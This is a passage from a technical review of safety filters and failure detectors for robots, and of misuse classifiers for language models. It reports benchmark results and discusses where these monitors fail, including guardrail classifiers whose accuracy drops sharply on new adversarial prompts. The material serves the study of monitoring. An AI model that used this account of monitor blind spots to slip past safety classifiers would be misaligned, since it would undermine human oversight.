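In the earlier example of the dropped box, the robot could still save the box in second 7 by stopping. If the log includes robots that stopped with a tilted box and didn't drop it, this method can label second 7 safe. From second 8 on, no action leads to a familiar safe state, so the method labels those seconds unsafe. But if no recorded robot stopped with a tilted box, it labels second 7 unsafe too, and the filter will be more cautious than it needs to be.

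Yu and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to avoid pedestrians while moving at up to 0.22 metres per second. The training data were 40 minutes of manual driving, about 15 of them successful and 25 ending in failure. The robot succeeded in 28 of 30 real runs, compared with 14 of 30 with an ordinary neural barrier. The ordinary barrier often produced loops and long detours. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to its training, which required fitting every recorded action, including the most cautious.

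The best alternative, standard navigation software with no learned barrier, succeeded in 26 of the 30 runs, only two fewer than the new method.

According to the paper, all of the method's failures came from pedestrian movements unlike those in the training data. A filter can keep the robot's part of the state close to the logged data by choosing familiar actions, but it can't control what the people around the robot do.

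### When the model's predictions are unreliable

All three methods need to predict where an action will lead, and those predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example using a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short code (the latent state) and predicts how actions change it. The training data never showed a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicted a path into that area, its prediction showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere in the image. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

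Their filter, UNISafe, measures how uncertain each prediction is. An ensemble of five or ten small networks, each starting from different random values, learns to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree on transitions like those in the log, since they have all learned from examples of them, and to disagree elsewhere. The measure of disagreement leaves out ordinary randomness, which more data would not remove. The filter then uses a new safety margin:

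margin = the lower of *ℓ* and *κ* × (*ε* − *u*)

Here *ℓ* is the usual margin, which is negative in recorded kinds of failure, *u* is the disagreement, *ε* is its threshold and *κ* is a positive constant. If *ℓ* = 2, *κ* = 1, *ε* = 1 and *u* = 1.3, the resulting margin is −0.3 and the transition counts as a failure. The method propagates these margins backwards much as V-OCBF does, but along predicted paths instead of recorded ones. The filter can therefore intervene before the system reaches the unfamiliar region.

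The threshold comes from conformal prediction on held-out runs. In the simulated tests, it ensures that at most about 5% of runs like those in the log have more than 5% of their steps flagged. Like other thresholds set this way, it limits only false alarms.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on failures missing from the log. A simulated car failed if it strayed too far to either side, and the training data consisted of 1,000 safe runs. The filter correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. The threshold *ε* had to be chosen carefully, because raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states correctly classified to 43%.

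This is good evidence that a filter can recognise an unrecorded failure, but the test was favourable. The forbidden region was the part of the space missing from the runs, so the unfamiliar states were almost the same as the unsafe ones.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model trained on 3,000 runs, some of which failed. The table shows results from 1,000 new starting positions.

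| What the filter treats as unsafe | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Recorded kinds of failure | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar states, after training on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Both (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Both, with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Avoiding unfamiliar states worked about as well as avoiding recorded failures, and combining the two worked better than either. Using the cruder measure of unfamiliarity, which did not separate gaps in what the model had learned from ordinary randomness, prevented slightly more failures, but over a quarter of the runs did not finish.

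The researchers also used a real robot arm to play Jenga, where players pull blocks from a tower. Their log had 720 runs, 90 of which ended in failure, so most of the ways a tower can fall were missing from it. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over, UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than a filter that accounted only for the recorded failures.

### Refusing safe novelty

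Many unfamiliar states are harmless, but a filter of this kind cannot identify which ones. Seo and colleagues met this problem in another test, where a car had to avoid an obstacle in the centre of the picture. Driving out of the picture was safe, but no training image showed it. To keep the filter from being too cautious, they tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the picture. They could do this because they knew the area was safe, which engineers with only a log would not know.

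Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe interferes more with a robot's task as the task becomes more complex. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe in *When World Models Lie* on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They then disturbed the model, for instance by feeding it delayed images. UNISafe had the fewest failures of the filters they tried, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and repeatedly switched to its fallback policy until the robot stalled.

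Retraining alone does not solve the problem, because if a filter always steers robots away from a new aisle, later logs will contain no runs there. Seo and colleagues suggest collecting more data where the model is uncertain. People would have to supervise that exploration, since some unfamiliar states will be dangerous.

### Novelty that looks familiar

Treating a new hazard as familiar is the more dangerous error. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. All the networks in the ensemble had learned the same normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction.

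Disagreement can also fall as a prediction moves further from what would really happen. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied long predictions by the type of world model that UNISafe uses. They found evidence that the predicted states drift towards regions with plenty of training data, where disagreement is low. This is a serious problem for a filter that learns about danger from its own model's predictions.

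Cao and Bansal address this by comparing each prediction with what the camera shows next. Their filter evaluates a range of possible states around the model's prediction, widens the range when recent errors have been large, and acts on the worst state within it. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The new filter was also tested on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In replays of runs where the arm had jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the failures. When images were delayed, the best of the older filters prevented failures in half as many runs as the new one. But the new filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. If the camera could not detect a glass door, the filter would not react until the robot hit it.

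A network can also lose a hazard when it compresses the image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* tests this with a ball in a maze and a block whose position changes between runs. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's latent state did not preserve it. A filter that read this state therefore treated both scenes the same way in every pair, allowing the push in 116 pairs and refusing it in 484.

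That filter still met its conformal limit, accepting about 2% of all dangerous actions. But most of the dangers were walls, and it accepted 15% of the dangerous actions that involved the block. Using a separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels, cut this to 3% and reduced the share of safe actions refused from 30% to 16%. The new encoder distinguished the two scenes in 86% of pairs, and both error rates fell because it kept the information that mattered for safety.

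Training on safety labels teaches an encoder to keep features that predict the recorded hazards, so it may discard features that matter only for unrecorded hazards, such as smoke from a battery. If it discards the smoke, it will represent a burning robot the same way as one that isn't burning.

With *AnySafe* (2025), a user can change what counts as a failure after training by showing the filter an image of a situation to avoid. The filter can adapt while the robot is running because the method treats images from the log as possible constraints during training. This works only for hazards that someone has thought of and can show in a picture.

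### No familiar state to return to

All these filters depend on finding an action that leads back to familiar states, and sometimes there isn't one. At each step, Yu and colleagues' controller samples possible actions and discards any that lead to an unsafe or unfamiliar state. If none are left, it returns an error. In tests with simulated robots, Tabbara and Sibai's filter instead chose the available action that came closest to satisfying the barrier condition. In Castañeda and colleagues' tests, the simple filter that rejected unlikely actions let the original command through, which removes the protection when the situation is least familiar.

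Seo and colleagues add a rule that the robot halts and asks a person for help if the fallback action is itself too uncertain. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when they changed the colour of the target block, because the model's predictions were still reliable. It halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

Halting in an unfamiliar state suits a robot arm holding a wooden block, but a drone must keep controlling its motors to stay in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. Drones and cars need a fallback whose safety does not depend on the log, such as a landing routine for the drone that engineers have tested separately.

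UNISafe also assumes that the system starts in a familiar, safe state. A warehouse robot switched on in a new building may not meet that condition. The robot will halt before moving if the building looks different enough, but if it looks similar, the robot will set off even though its filter won't account for hazards specific to that building.

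## Failure detectors for robots on new tasks

A robot in a new building needs a monitor that can tell danger from unfamiliarity. One approach is to train the monitor on both failures and successes, in the hope that failures look alike wherever they happen. Researchers tried this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, before trying it on large robot models.

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. After about four hours, a classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions took over. It prevented all simple catastrophes. It reduced the number of more complex ones but did not eliminate them, and the program found situations that the classifier misclassified.

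Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested trained programs in new environments. Programs that performed perfectly in training could still fail dangerously there. In a simple grid world, a classifier that blocked dangerous moves helped reduce catastrophes significantly. In CoinRun, a more varied platform game, similar methods made no significant difference, but disagreement within an ensemble of networks helped predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, which could be enough time to call a person.

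### How SAFE works

*SAFE* applies the same idea to vision-language-action models. Its detector takes the activations in the model's last layer, just before the model turns them into movements, and combines them into one list of numbers per step. It needs only a "succeeded" or "failed" label for each run.

One version of the detector uses a small two-layer network (an MLP) to give each step a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total. If the first four steps get 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is 1.9. Training pushes every step's number towards 1 in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. The other version uses an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and its score stays between 0 and 1. Both networks are kept small to stop them memorising the training tasks. They train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond to each of the robot's decisions.

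The researchers expected this to work on new tasks because of a pattern in the activations of a robot model called π0-FAST. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, those from failing runs on different tasks gathered in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In one run, the activations stayed outside the zone until the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE was tested in two simulators and on a real robot arm. In LIBERO-10, it was trained on seven tasks, and three were kept unseen. In SimplerEnv, each of two robots had three seen tasks and one unseen. The real arm had 13 tasks, three of them unseen, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. Each test was repeated with different random splits of the tasks.

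LIBERO's failed runs always last until the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would separate them perfectly from the successes. To prevent this, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the same step, set by the shortest run.

### SAFE on unseen tasks

The table gives AUROC on new runs of seen tasks, then on unseen tasks. The last column is for logpZO, Xu and colleagues' detector of unfamiliar states, which the SAFE researchers adapted for the comparison.

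| Test | SAFE, MLP | SAFE, LSTM | Adapted logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, OpenVLA | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| LIBERO-10, π0-FAST | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| LIBERO-10, π0 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.73 |
| SimplerEnv, π0 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.75 |
| Average of the four | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.71 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.52 |

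In simulation, SAFE performed only slightly worse on unseen tasks than on seen ones. The MLP version's average score fell from 0.814 to 0.780 and the LSTM version's from 0.823 to 0.770, while logpZO's fell further, from 0.797 to 0.710.

This comparison can't show that training on failures helps a detector cope with new tasks, because every detector in the table was trained on failures. LogpZO normally learns from successes alone, but here the researchers trained one copy on successes and another on failures, and used the difference between their scores. Much of SAFE's lead also comes from OpenVLA. On unseen tasks with the other two LIBERO models, logpZO did about as well as SAFE's MLP version or better.

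*SAFE* also includes some methods that do not train on any runs. One samples ten actions at each step and measures how much they vary. Its average score on unseen simulated tasks was 0.708, clearly below SAFE's. But another, which compares the robot's successive plans where they overlap, scored best on unseen tasks with π0-FAST (0.853), and variation in the gripper commands alone scored best with π0 (0.752). However, drawing ten samples makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

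On the real arm, the MLP version's score fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones, which is closer to guessing than to 0.87. The researchers found no clear failure zone in the real arm's activations and suggest that the tasks, which ranged from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth, were too diverse for their failures to have a common meaning. In simulation, most failures of a given model looked alike. π0-FAST's arm usually became unstable and moved out of the picture, and OpenVLA usually froze or shook in place. A detector that learned to recognise a frozen arm on seven tasks would recognise it on the other three.

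The simulated tests may also have been easier because some simulated tasks fail much more often than others, so a detector can do better by recognising a hard task. On the real arm, every task had equal numbers of successes and failures, so recognising the task didn't help. SAFE seems to detect something like task difficulty, because with π0-FAST in simulation it flagged about 40% of failures after the first step, before the robot had done much that could go wrong.

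False alarms also rose on new tasks. The researchers set thresholds by conformal prediction on successful runs of seen tasks. On unseen tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate exceeded the intended limit in three of the five settings.

### Learning from successes alone

Xu and colleagues argue against training on failures, because failures are too varied to list. They show one robot policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) failing in six ways at the simple job of putting a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, came to rest on the peg at three different tilts, or never left the table. A classifier trained on some of these failures may miss the others.

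Their method, FAIL-Detect, turns each moment into a single score and compares it with a threshold that changes over the run. They tried several scores, and logpZO was the best. It works in three steps:

1. Train a network on observations from successful runs, so that it transforms them into random noise with a standard normal distribution.
2. Pass each new observation through the network.
3. Square the resulting numbers and add them up.

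If an observation consists of 100 numbers, a familiar one should score about 100, because each squared number averages 1. An observation unlike those in the successful runs tends to score higher, and might score 200.

LogpZO uses only the robot's observations, so it may raise an alarm in an unfamiliar scene that the robot can handle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector meant to avoid such false alarms. FIPER raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's choice of action is also uncertain.

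FIPER measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation (RND). A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained on successful runs to predict those numbers. The second network's predictions are usually worse on observations unlike its training data, so FIPER uses the size of its error as the unfamiliarity score.

FIPER measures the robot's uncertainty by sampling many possible action sequences and computing their entropy, which is low when the sequences form tight clusters and high when they scatter. Entropy works better here than variance because it stays low when the robot has more than one good plan. If half the sampled actions go left around an obstacle and half go right, the variance is large, but the entropy is low because the actions form two tight clusters. When the robot has no good plan, the actions point everywhere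 and the entropy is high.

FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so one odd moment affects it less. Römer and colleagues also tried adding up scores from the start of the run, but this caught failures very late, mostly because failed runs last longer.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The detectors learned from 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real task. The researchers then caused failures by changing the conditions, such as by using blocks of a new size. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO. It ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair.

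FIPER reached that 0.78 balanced accuracy by catching 91% of failures, but it also flagged about 35% of successful runs, although the target false-alarm rates were between 1% and 10%. Some of the successful runs took place in changed conditions, which no calibration run covered, and the type of threshold used in the main results has no guarantee on false alarms over a whole run. With a stricter threshold that has such a guarantee, FIPER caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs, and its balanced accuracy was again 0.78. The warnings came later, about 47% of the way through the run instead of 30%.

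Requiring both signals was important because, with the main type of threshold, raising an alarm on either signal caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successes.

Römer and colleagues did not compare FIPER with a detector trained on failures. They also built a separate detector for each task, so their results do not show how FIPER would perform on a new task.

### Predicting the result of an action

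SAFE is tied to the robot model whose activations it reads. *ReAP*, from October 2026, describes a detector that uses only camera images and the robot's proposed actions. The detector has two parts, both trained on successful and failed runs.

One part estimates the current risk. A general-purpose image network, which the researchers leave unchanged, processes the camera images. Newly trained layers compress its output into a short list of numbers and turn that list into a risk score.

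The other part takes the same short list and up to ten of the robot's proposed actions, and predicts what the list will be after the robot carries them out. The scoring layer from the first part then rates this predicted list. If a gripper just beside a cup is about to close too early, for example, the current image looks normal, but the predicted list may resemble those from earlier failed grasps, so the alarm can come before the gripper moves.

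The predictor uses the actions. Replacing them with actions from another run of the same task lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.764 to 0.665.

ReAP raises an alarm if either its predictor or its detector does, whereas FIPER requires both of its parts to agree. In one test with OpenVLA, 75 of 150 runs failed and the target false-alarm rate was 15%. The predictor alone caught 58 of the 75 failures and flagged 13 of the 75 successes, and the detector alone caught 45 failures and flagged 14 successes. Together they caught 62 failures but flagged 21 successes, a false-alarm rate of 28%. Keeping the combined rate to 15% would require a stricter limit for each part.

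Because ReAP does not read the robot model's activations, it can also monitor a model whose runs it was not trained on. When trained on OpenVLA's runs, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.818 on π0's, compared with 0.865 when trained on π0's own. When trained on π0's runs, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.676 on OpenVLA's, compared with 0.770 when trained on OpenVLA's own. This transfer is useful for a company that updates its robots' software, though the tasks were the same in training and testing.

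### Are failures worth having?

*ReAP* makes a more direct comparison than SAFE does, because its versions of logpZO and RND trained only on successes. The table gives balanced accuracy on familiar tasks. The first two robot models performed the ten LIBERO tasks, and the other two each performed eight simulated two-armed tasks.

| Detector | Trained on failures? | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
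|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | No | 0.715 | 0.874 | 0.733 | 0.585 |
| logpZO | No | 0.531 | 0.862 | 0.775 | 0.561 |
| FIPER | No | 0.808 | 0.866 | 0.815 | 0.597 |
| SAFE, MLP | Yes | 0.687 | 0.869 | 0.668 | 0.559 |
| SAFE, LSTM | Yes | 0.528 | 0.871 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| ReAP | Yes | 0.770 | 0.865 | 0.785 | 0.779 |

A success-only detector scores highest for three of the four robot models. FIPER scores higher than both versions of SAFE with OpenVLA and π0.5, while all six detectors score nearly the same with π0.

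The ranking changes under the paper's preferred measure, which gives a caught failure less credit the later the alarm comes. An alarm halfway through a failed run scores 0.5, and a missed failure scores 0. The mean score over failed runs is then averaged with the share of successful runs that had no alarm, so a detector that caught every failure at the halfway point, with no false alarms, would score (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. On this measure ReAP is first with all four models, and FIPER falls behind SAFE's MLP version with OpenVLA (0.559 against 0.622) because it raised its alarms late.

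The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SAFE on balanced accuracy. ReAP retrained SAFE with labels that rise through each failed run, as it did for its own detector. With its original labels, SAFE's MLP version had a balanced accuracy of 0.797 with OpenVLA, almost the same as FIPER's 0.808. But its average detection time was then 93% of the way through failed runs, counting missed failures as 100%, which is so late that it was nearly useless for preventing failures. Most of the 12-point gap between FIPER and SAFE in that column comes from the labels.

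The results were mixed again on a real two-armed robot, with 40 test runs per task. logpZO matched SAFE at stacking plates (0.893 and 0.892), and FIPER matched ReAP at picking up cubes (0.800 each). At folding cloth, FIPER was barely better than guessing, while ReAP reached 0.713 and SAFE 0.688.

The researchers also trained the detectors on seven LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA and tested them on three others. ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 0.677, RND 0.661, SAFE's MLP version 0.653, its LSTM version 0.632, FIPER 0.600 and logpZO 0.592. The four detectors that had done best with OpenVLA on familiar tasks scored lower on the new ones, while logpZO and SAFE's LSTM version scored somewhat higher, so the scores were closer together. ReAP's score varied by about 0.07 between repeats, so its 0.016 lead over RND is weak evidence that it is better. The researchers also used runs from the new tasks to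 set the alarm thresholds, which made the test easier. Of the tests in these studies, this one comes closest to directly measuring whether recorded failures help on new tasks, and it found no clear benefit.

Several differences explain why the papers seem to disagree:

| | SAFE | FIPER | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot policy | Large models for many tasks | Small policies for one task each | Mostly large models for many tasks |
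| Main test | Unseen tasks | Same task, changed conditions | Familiar tasks |
| How logpZO trained | Successes and failures | Successes only | Successes only |
| Main measure | AUROC, with no threshold | Accuracy weighted for early alarms | Accuracy weighted for early alarms |

The robot model probably matters most. On the same ten LIBERO tasks, logpZO's balanced accuracy was 0.531 with OpenVLA and 0.862 with π0. No two detectors in the table differ by that much on a single model. A company that chose a detector by its published average could easily pick the wrong one for its own robots.

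### Judging finished attempts

The tests so far come from the teams that built the detectors. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) compared 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. About three-quarters of the failures happened naturally. In the rest, someone made a mistake on purpose, scripted one, or edited a recording afterwards.

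All 13 are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Each model is given a recording of a finished attempt and the robot's instruction, and outputs whether the attempt succeeded. This is easier than monitoring in one way, because the outcome has already happened. It is still relevant to monitoring because engineers use such models to label the runs that monitors learn from. SAFE and FIPER could not be included because they need access to the robot's policy while it runs.

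The best model was Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Five of the 13 were specialists that had trained on robot failures. All five scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. They also scored below the models from which their developers had started:

| Specialist | Its score | Score of its base model |
|---|---|---|
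| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

None of the specialists improved on its base, although two of these gaps are too small to matter. FailSense-Calvin-3B comes from *I-FailSense*, whose detector had reached 89% on a dataset full of failures unlike its training examples. FailSense-Calvin-3B did no better than guessing across these 13 sources (the 14th contains only failures).

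Class imbalance inflated some of the published scores. RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy was 80.6%, but 79.7% of the test examples were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well. On 60 attempts from the same source, half of them successful, it correctly labeled all 30 failures but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

Detectors did best on tasks where success could be judged by which object had moved, and worst on tasks where it depended on contact. On recordings of robots fitting parts into a board, no model scored above 0.60. A peg that is fully in its hole and one that stops just short may differ by only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini first find the relevant part of the image and then judge a crop of it, which raised its average score from 0.773 to 0.797.

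### Did staged failures spoil the specialists?

Training on artificial failures may explain the specialists' poor results. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) made the failures in their training set of about 31,000 examples by altering successful runs. In simulation, they changed the robot's actions, for example by leaving the gripper open. They could not do that with recordings of real robots, so they changed either the instruction or the final image. A video of a robot putting a carrot in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction mentions a plate instead. Replacing the final image with the first one makes it look as if nothing happened.

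A detector can learn to spot these mismatches without learning what a slipping grasp looks like. Guardian's results fit this explanation. It beat its base model on edited recordings of the kind it had trained on, where it scored 0.85, and on robot runs that its developers had recorded. On the other 11 sources, it averaged 0.596, below its base model's 0.639.

But Pacaud and colleagues also had good results on data from elsewhere. Guardian's accuracy was 0.86 at judging actions in RoboFail, a set of failures that other researchers had collected. In FailBench, Guardian recognised only 30% of the 30 failed attempts taken from the real-robot part of RoboFail. Some of this decline may be due to the change of format, since Guardian trained on pictures from before and after a single step of a task, and FailBench showed it a whole attempt.

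Other evidence also suggests that staged failures are only part of the explanation. ViFailback trained on failures of a real robot and fell furthest below its base model. Staged failures also seem easier than natural ones for models that never trained on them. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.74 on the eight sources with natural failures and about 0.80 on the four with staged or edited ones, and the second-best model, Gemma-4-31B-it, shows a similar gap. The sources differ in many other ways, but the gap is a reason to distrust any detector's score on staged failures.

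To settle the question, researchers would need to train two copies of one model, one on staged failures and the other on natural ones. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *World Models Dream of Success*, using a world model that predicts how likely an action is to succeed. To create failures, they altered the actions in successful runs, for instance by releasing an object too early, then had the robot carry out the altered actions and recorded what happened. If the robot succeeded anyway, they labelled the run a success.

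Training on these constructed failures worked much better than training on the same number of natural ones. The average difference between the model's ratings of successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the constructed failures and 0.014 with the natural ones. The comparison probably favored the constructed failures somewhat, since the paper's main tests use failures made in the same way. Still, the result suggests that constructed failures can be useful if a robot has actually carried them out. Pairs of runs that start identically and end differently show which action made the difference, and a log of natural failures has few such pairs.

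### New tasks are not new failure types

SAFE and ReAP, like *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, test detectors on held-out tasks but not on held-out types of failure. A detector could do well on every unseen task in these studies and still miss a type of failure that was absent from its training data, such as a battery fire.

SAFE's real-arm experiment may be a partial exception. Its tasks were as different as closing a door and unfolding a cloth, so holding out three of them probably held out some kinds of failure by accident. That could explain part of the fall from 0.87 to 0.64, but the paper does not separate the effect of new failures from that of new surroundings.

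*World Models Dream of Success* does include a test of this kind. The researchers spoiled runs in up to six ways, such as a weak grip, a tilted wrist or overshooting the object. They left individual types of failure out of training and then tested the model on them. It learned to recognise some of these types from the others, but not all, which the researchers describe as "uneven transfer".

They also tested the model on groups of tasks that had no constructed failures in its training data. On the group that had supplied the failures, AUROC rose from 0.495 to 0.743. On two other groups it rose by about half as much, to 0.629 and 0.587, and on the group with the longest tasks it stayed at about 0.49. Ordinary training had already covered all of these tasks, so what the model learned about failure did not transfer well even between tasks it had been trained on.

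Detectors trained only on successes always face the harder test, because every failure type is new to them. FIPER is one such detector, so its balanced accuracy of 0.78 was achieved on failure types it never trained on. The researchers did use results on failures to choose its window length and type of threshold, which may have helped a little. On a new task, successes are unfamiliar to FIPER too, which is the weakness SAFE was designed to fix.

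Researchers could run the same test on failure-trained detectors without new recordings. REASSEMBLE, one of FailBench's sources, contains 516 failed assembly actions, annotated with types such as a bad grasp, a missed alignment and a failed twist. Researchers could leave one type out of training at a time, then test the resulting detector and one trained only on successes on the same runs.

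## Misuse classifiers for language models

A misuse classifier is a safety monitor for a language model. It classifies requests to the model, or the model's replies, as harmful or harmless. Its developers face the same problem as robot engineers, because they train it on known kinds of misuse and future misuse may be different.

### Learning from labelled text

Developers train a misuse classifier on requests and replies that people or other language models have labelled "safe" or "harmful", often with a category such as violence or self-harm. They usually start with a pretrained language model and adjust it until its scores match the labels. The standard penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The penalty for a harmful request is 0.22 if the classifier gives "harmful" a probability of 0.8, but 2.30 if it gives 0.1, so training focuses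 on the examples that the classifier gets badly wrong.

Many classifiers, such as Meta's LlamaGuard, generate their verdicts as text. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model that reads the request together with a list of possible labels and scores every label at once. It has 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 27 billion for competing models, and is nearly as accurate as the best of them on public tests. Its training set came from an earlier classifier project, and GPT-4.1 added the categories of harm, so some of its labels are model predictions.

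### Finding rare misuse in real traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation classifier. In a sample of real requests, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At that rate, a random sample of 2,000 requests has about a 29% chance of containing at least one hateful threat.

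Public datasets contain many more examples, but a classifier trained on them did badly on OpenAI's traffic. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (a perfect score is 1), which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 from real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
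| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped much less than a similar number of real ones, so the improvement in the last column probably comes more from the kind of data than the amount. Real requests were usually longer than the public examples, many of which came from Wikipedia or Twitter. One version of the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because so many of its hateful examples were tweets.

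To find rare examples in real traffic, Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the classifier helps to choose its own training data:

1. Train the classifier on the examples labelled so far.
2. Use it to score 500,000 real requests.
3. Choose about 2,000 of them for people to label. Some are random, some have high scores, and some have scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
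4. Add the new labels to the training set and repeat.

About 1.85% of the requests chosen this way involved self-harm, compared with 0.09% of randomly selected requests. In a batch of 2,000, that is about 37 examples instead of 2. After three rounds, the classifier had improved more in every category than one trained on requests selected at random.

Active learning mostly finds more of the kinds of misuse that the classifier already partly recognises. If the classifier confidently scores a new kind of misuse as safe, people can see examples of it only among the requests selected at random. For misuse as rare as hateful threats, a random sample would need about 17,600 requests to have a 95% chance of including an example.

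The researchers also tried the shared-representation strategy from domain adaptation, using 100,000 unlabelled real requests to train the classifier to represent public and real text similarly. This raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 when all the labelled examples were public. Once the training set included labelled real requests, it barely raised the self-harm score and slightly lowered the score for hateful content. The researchers suspect that no single representation worked very well for both kinds of text.

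### Judging a reply before it is finished

Many current classifiers have to stop a harmful reply while the language model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. After every token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates whether the whole reply will be harmful.

This raises the same labelling problem as a failed robot run, because one label covers the whole reply, including any harmless opening.

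Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later version of the system, solve this by weighting the penalty at each token:

weight of a token = exp(*z*/*τ*) / (sum of exp(*z*/*τ*) over all tokens)

Here *z* is the classifier's log odds of harm, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and *τ* is a constant, set to 1. If three positions in a harmful reply have log odds of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99% of the weight. The classifier can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless reply, the same rule puts most of the penalty on the most confident false alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* similarly compares only the worst moments of failed and successful runs.

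The later system also works in two stages. A classifier that uses very little compute screens all traffic by reading the activations that Claude has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the reply together. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. It therefore rarely interrupts people, but the flag rate doesn't measure what share of misuse it catches.

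### A large drop on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points from the public prompts to the new ones. Young concludes that developers should choose classifiers mainly by how well they generalise.

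Harmless prompts made up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a classifier that let almost everything through would seem to get much worse on the new set. The paper's totals give a rough estimate of each classifier's accuracy on harmful prompts alone. Each estimate is a range because it depends on how many of the ten harmless new prompts the classifier got right.

| Classifier | All public | All new | Harmful public | Harmful new |
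|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
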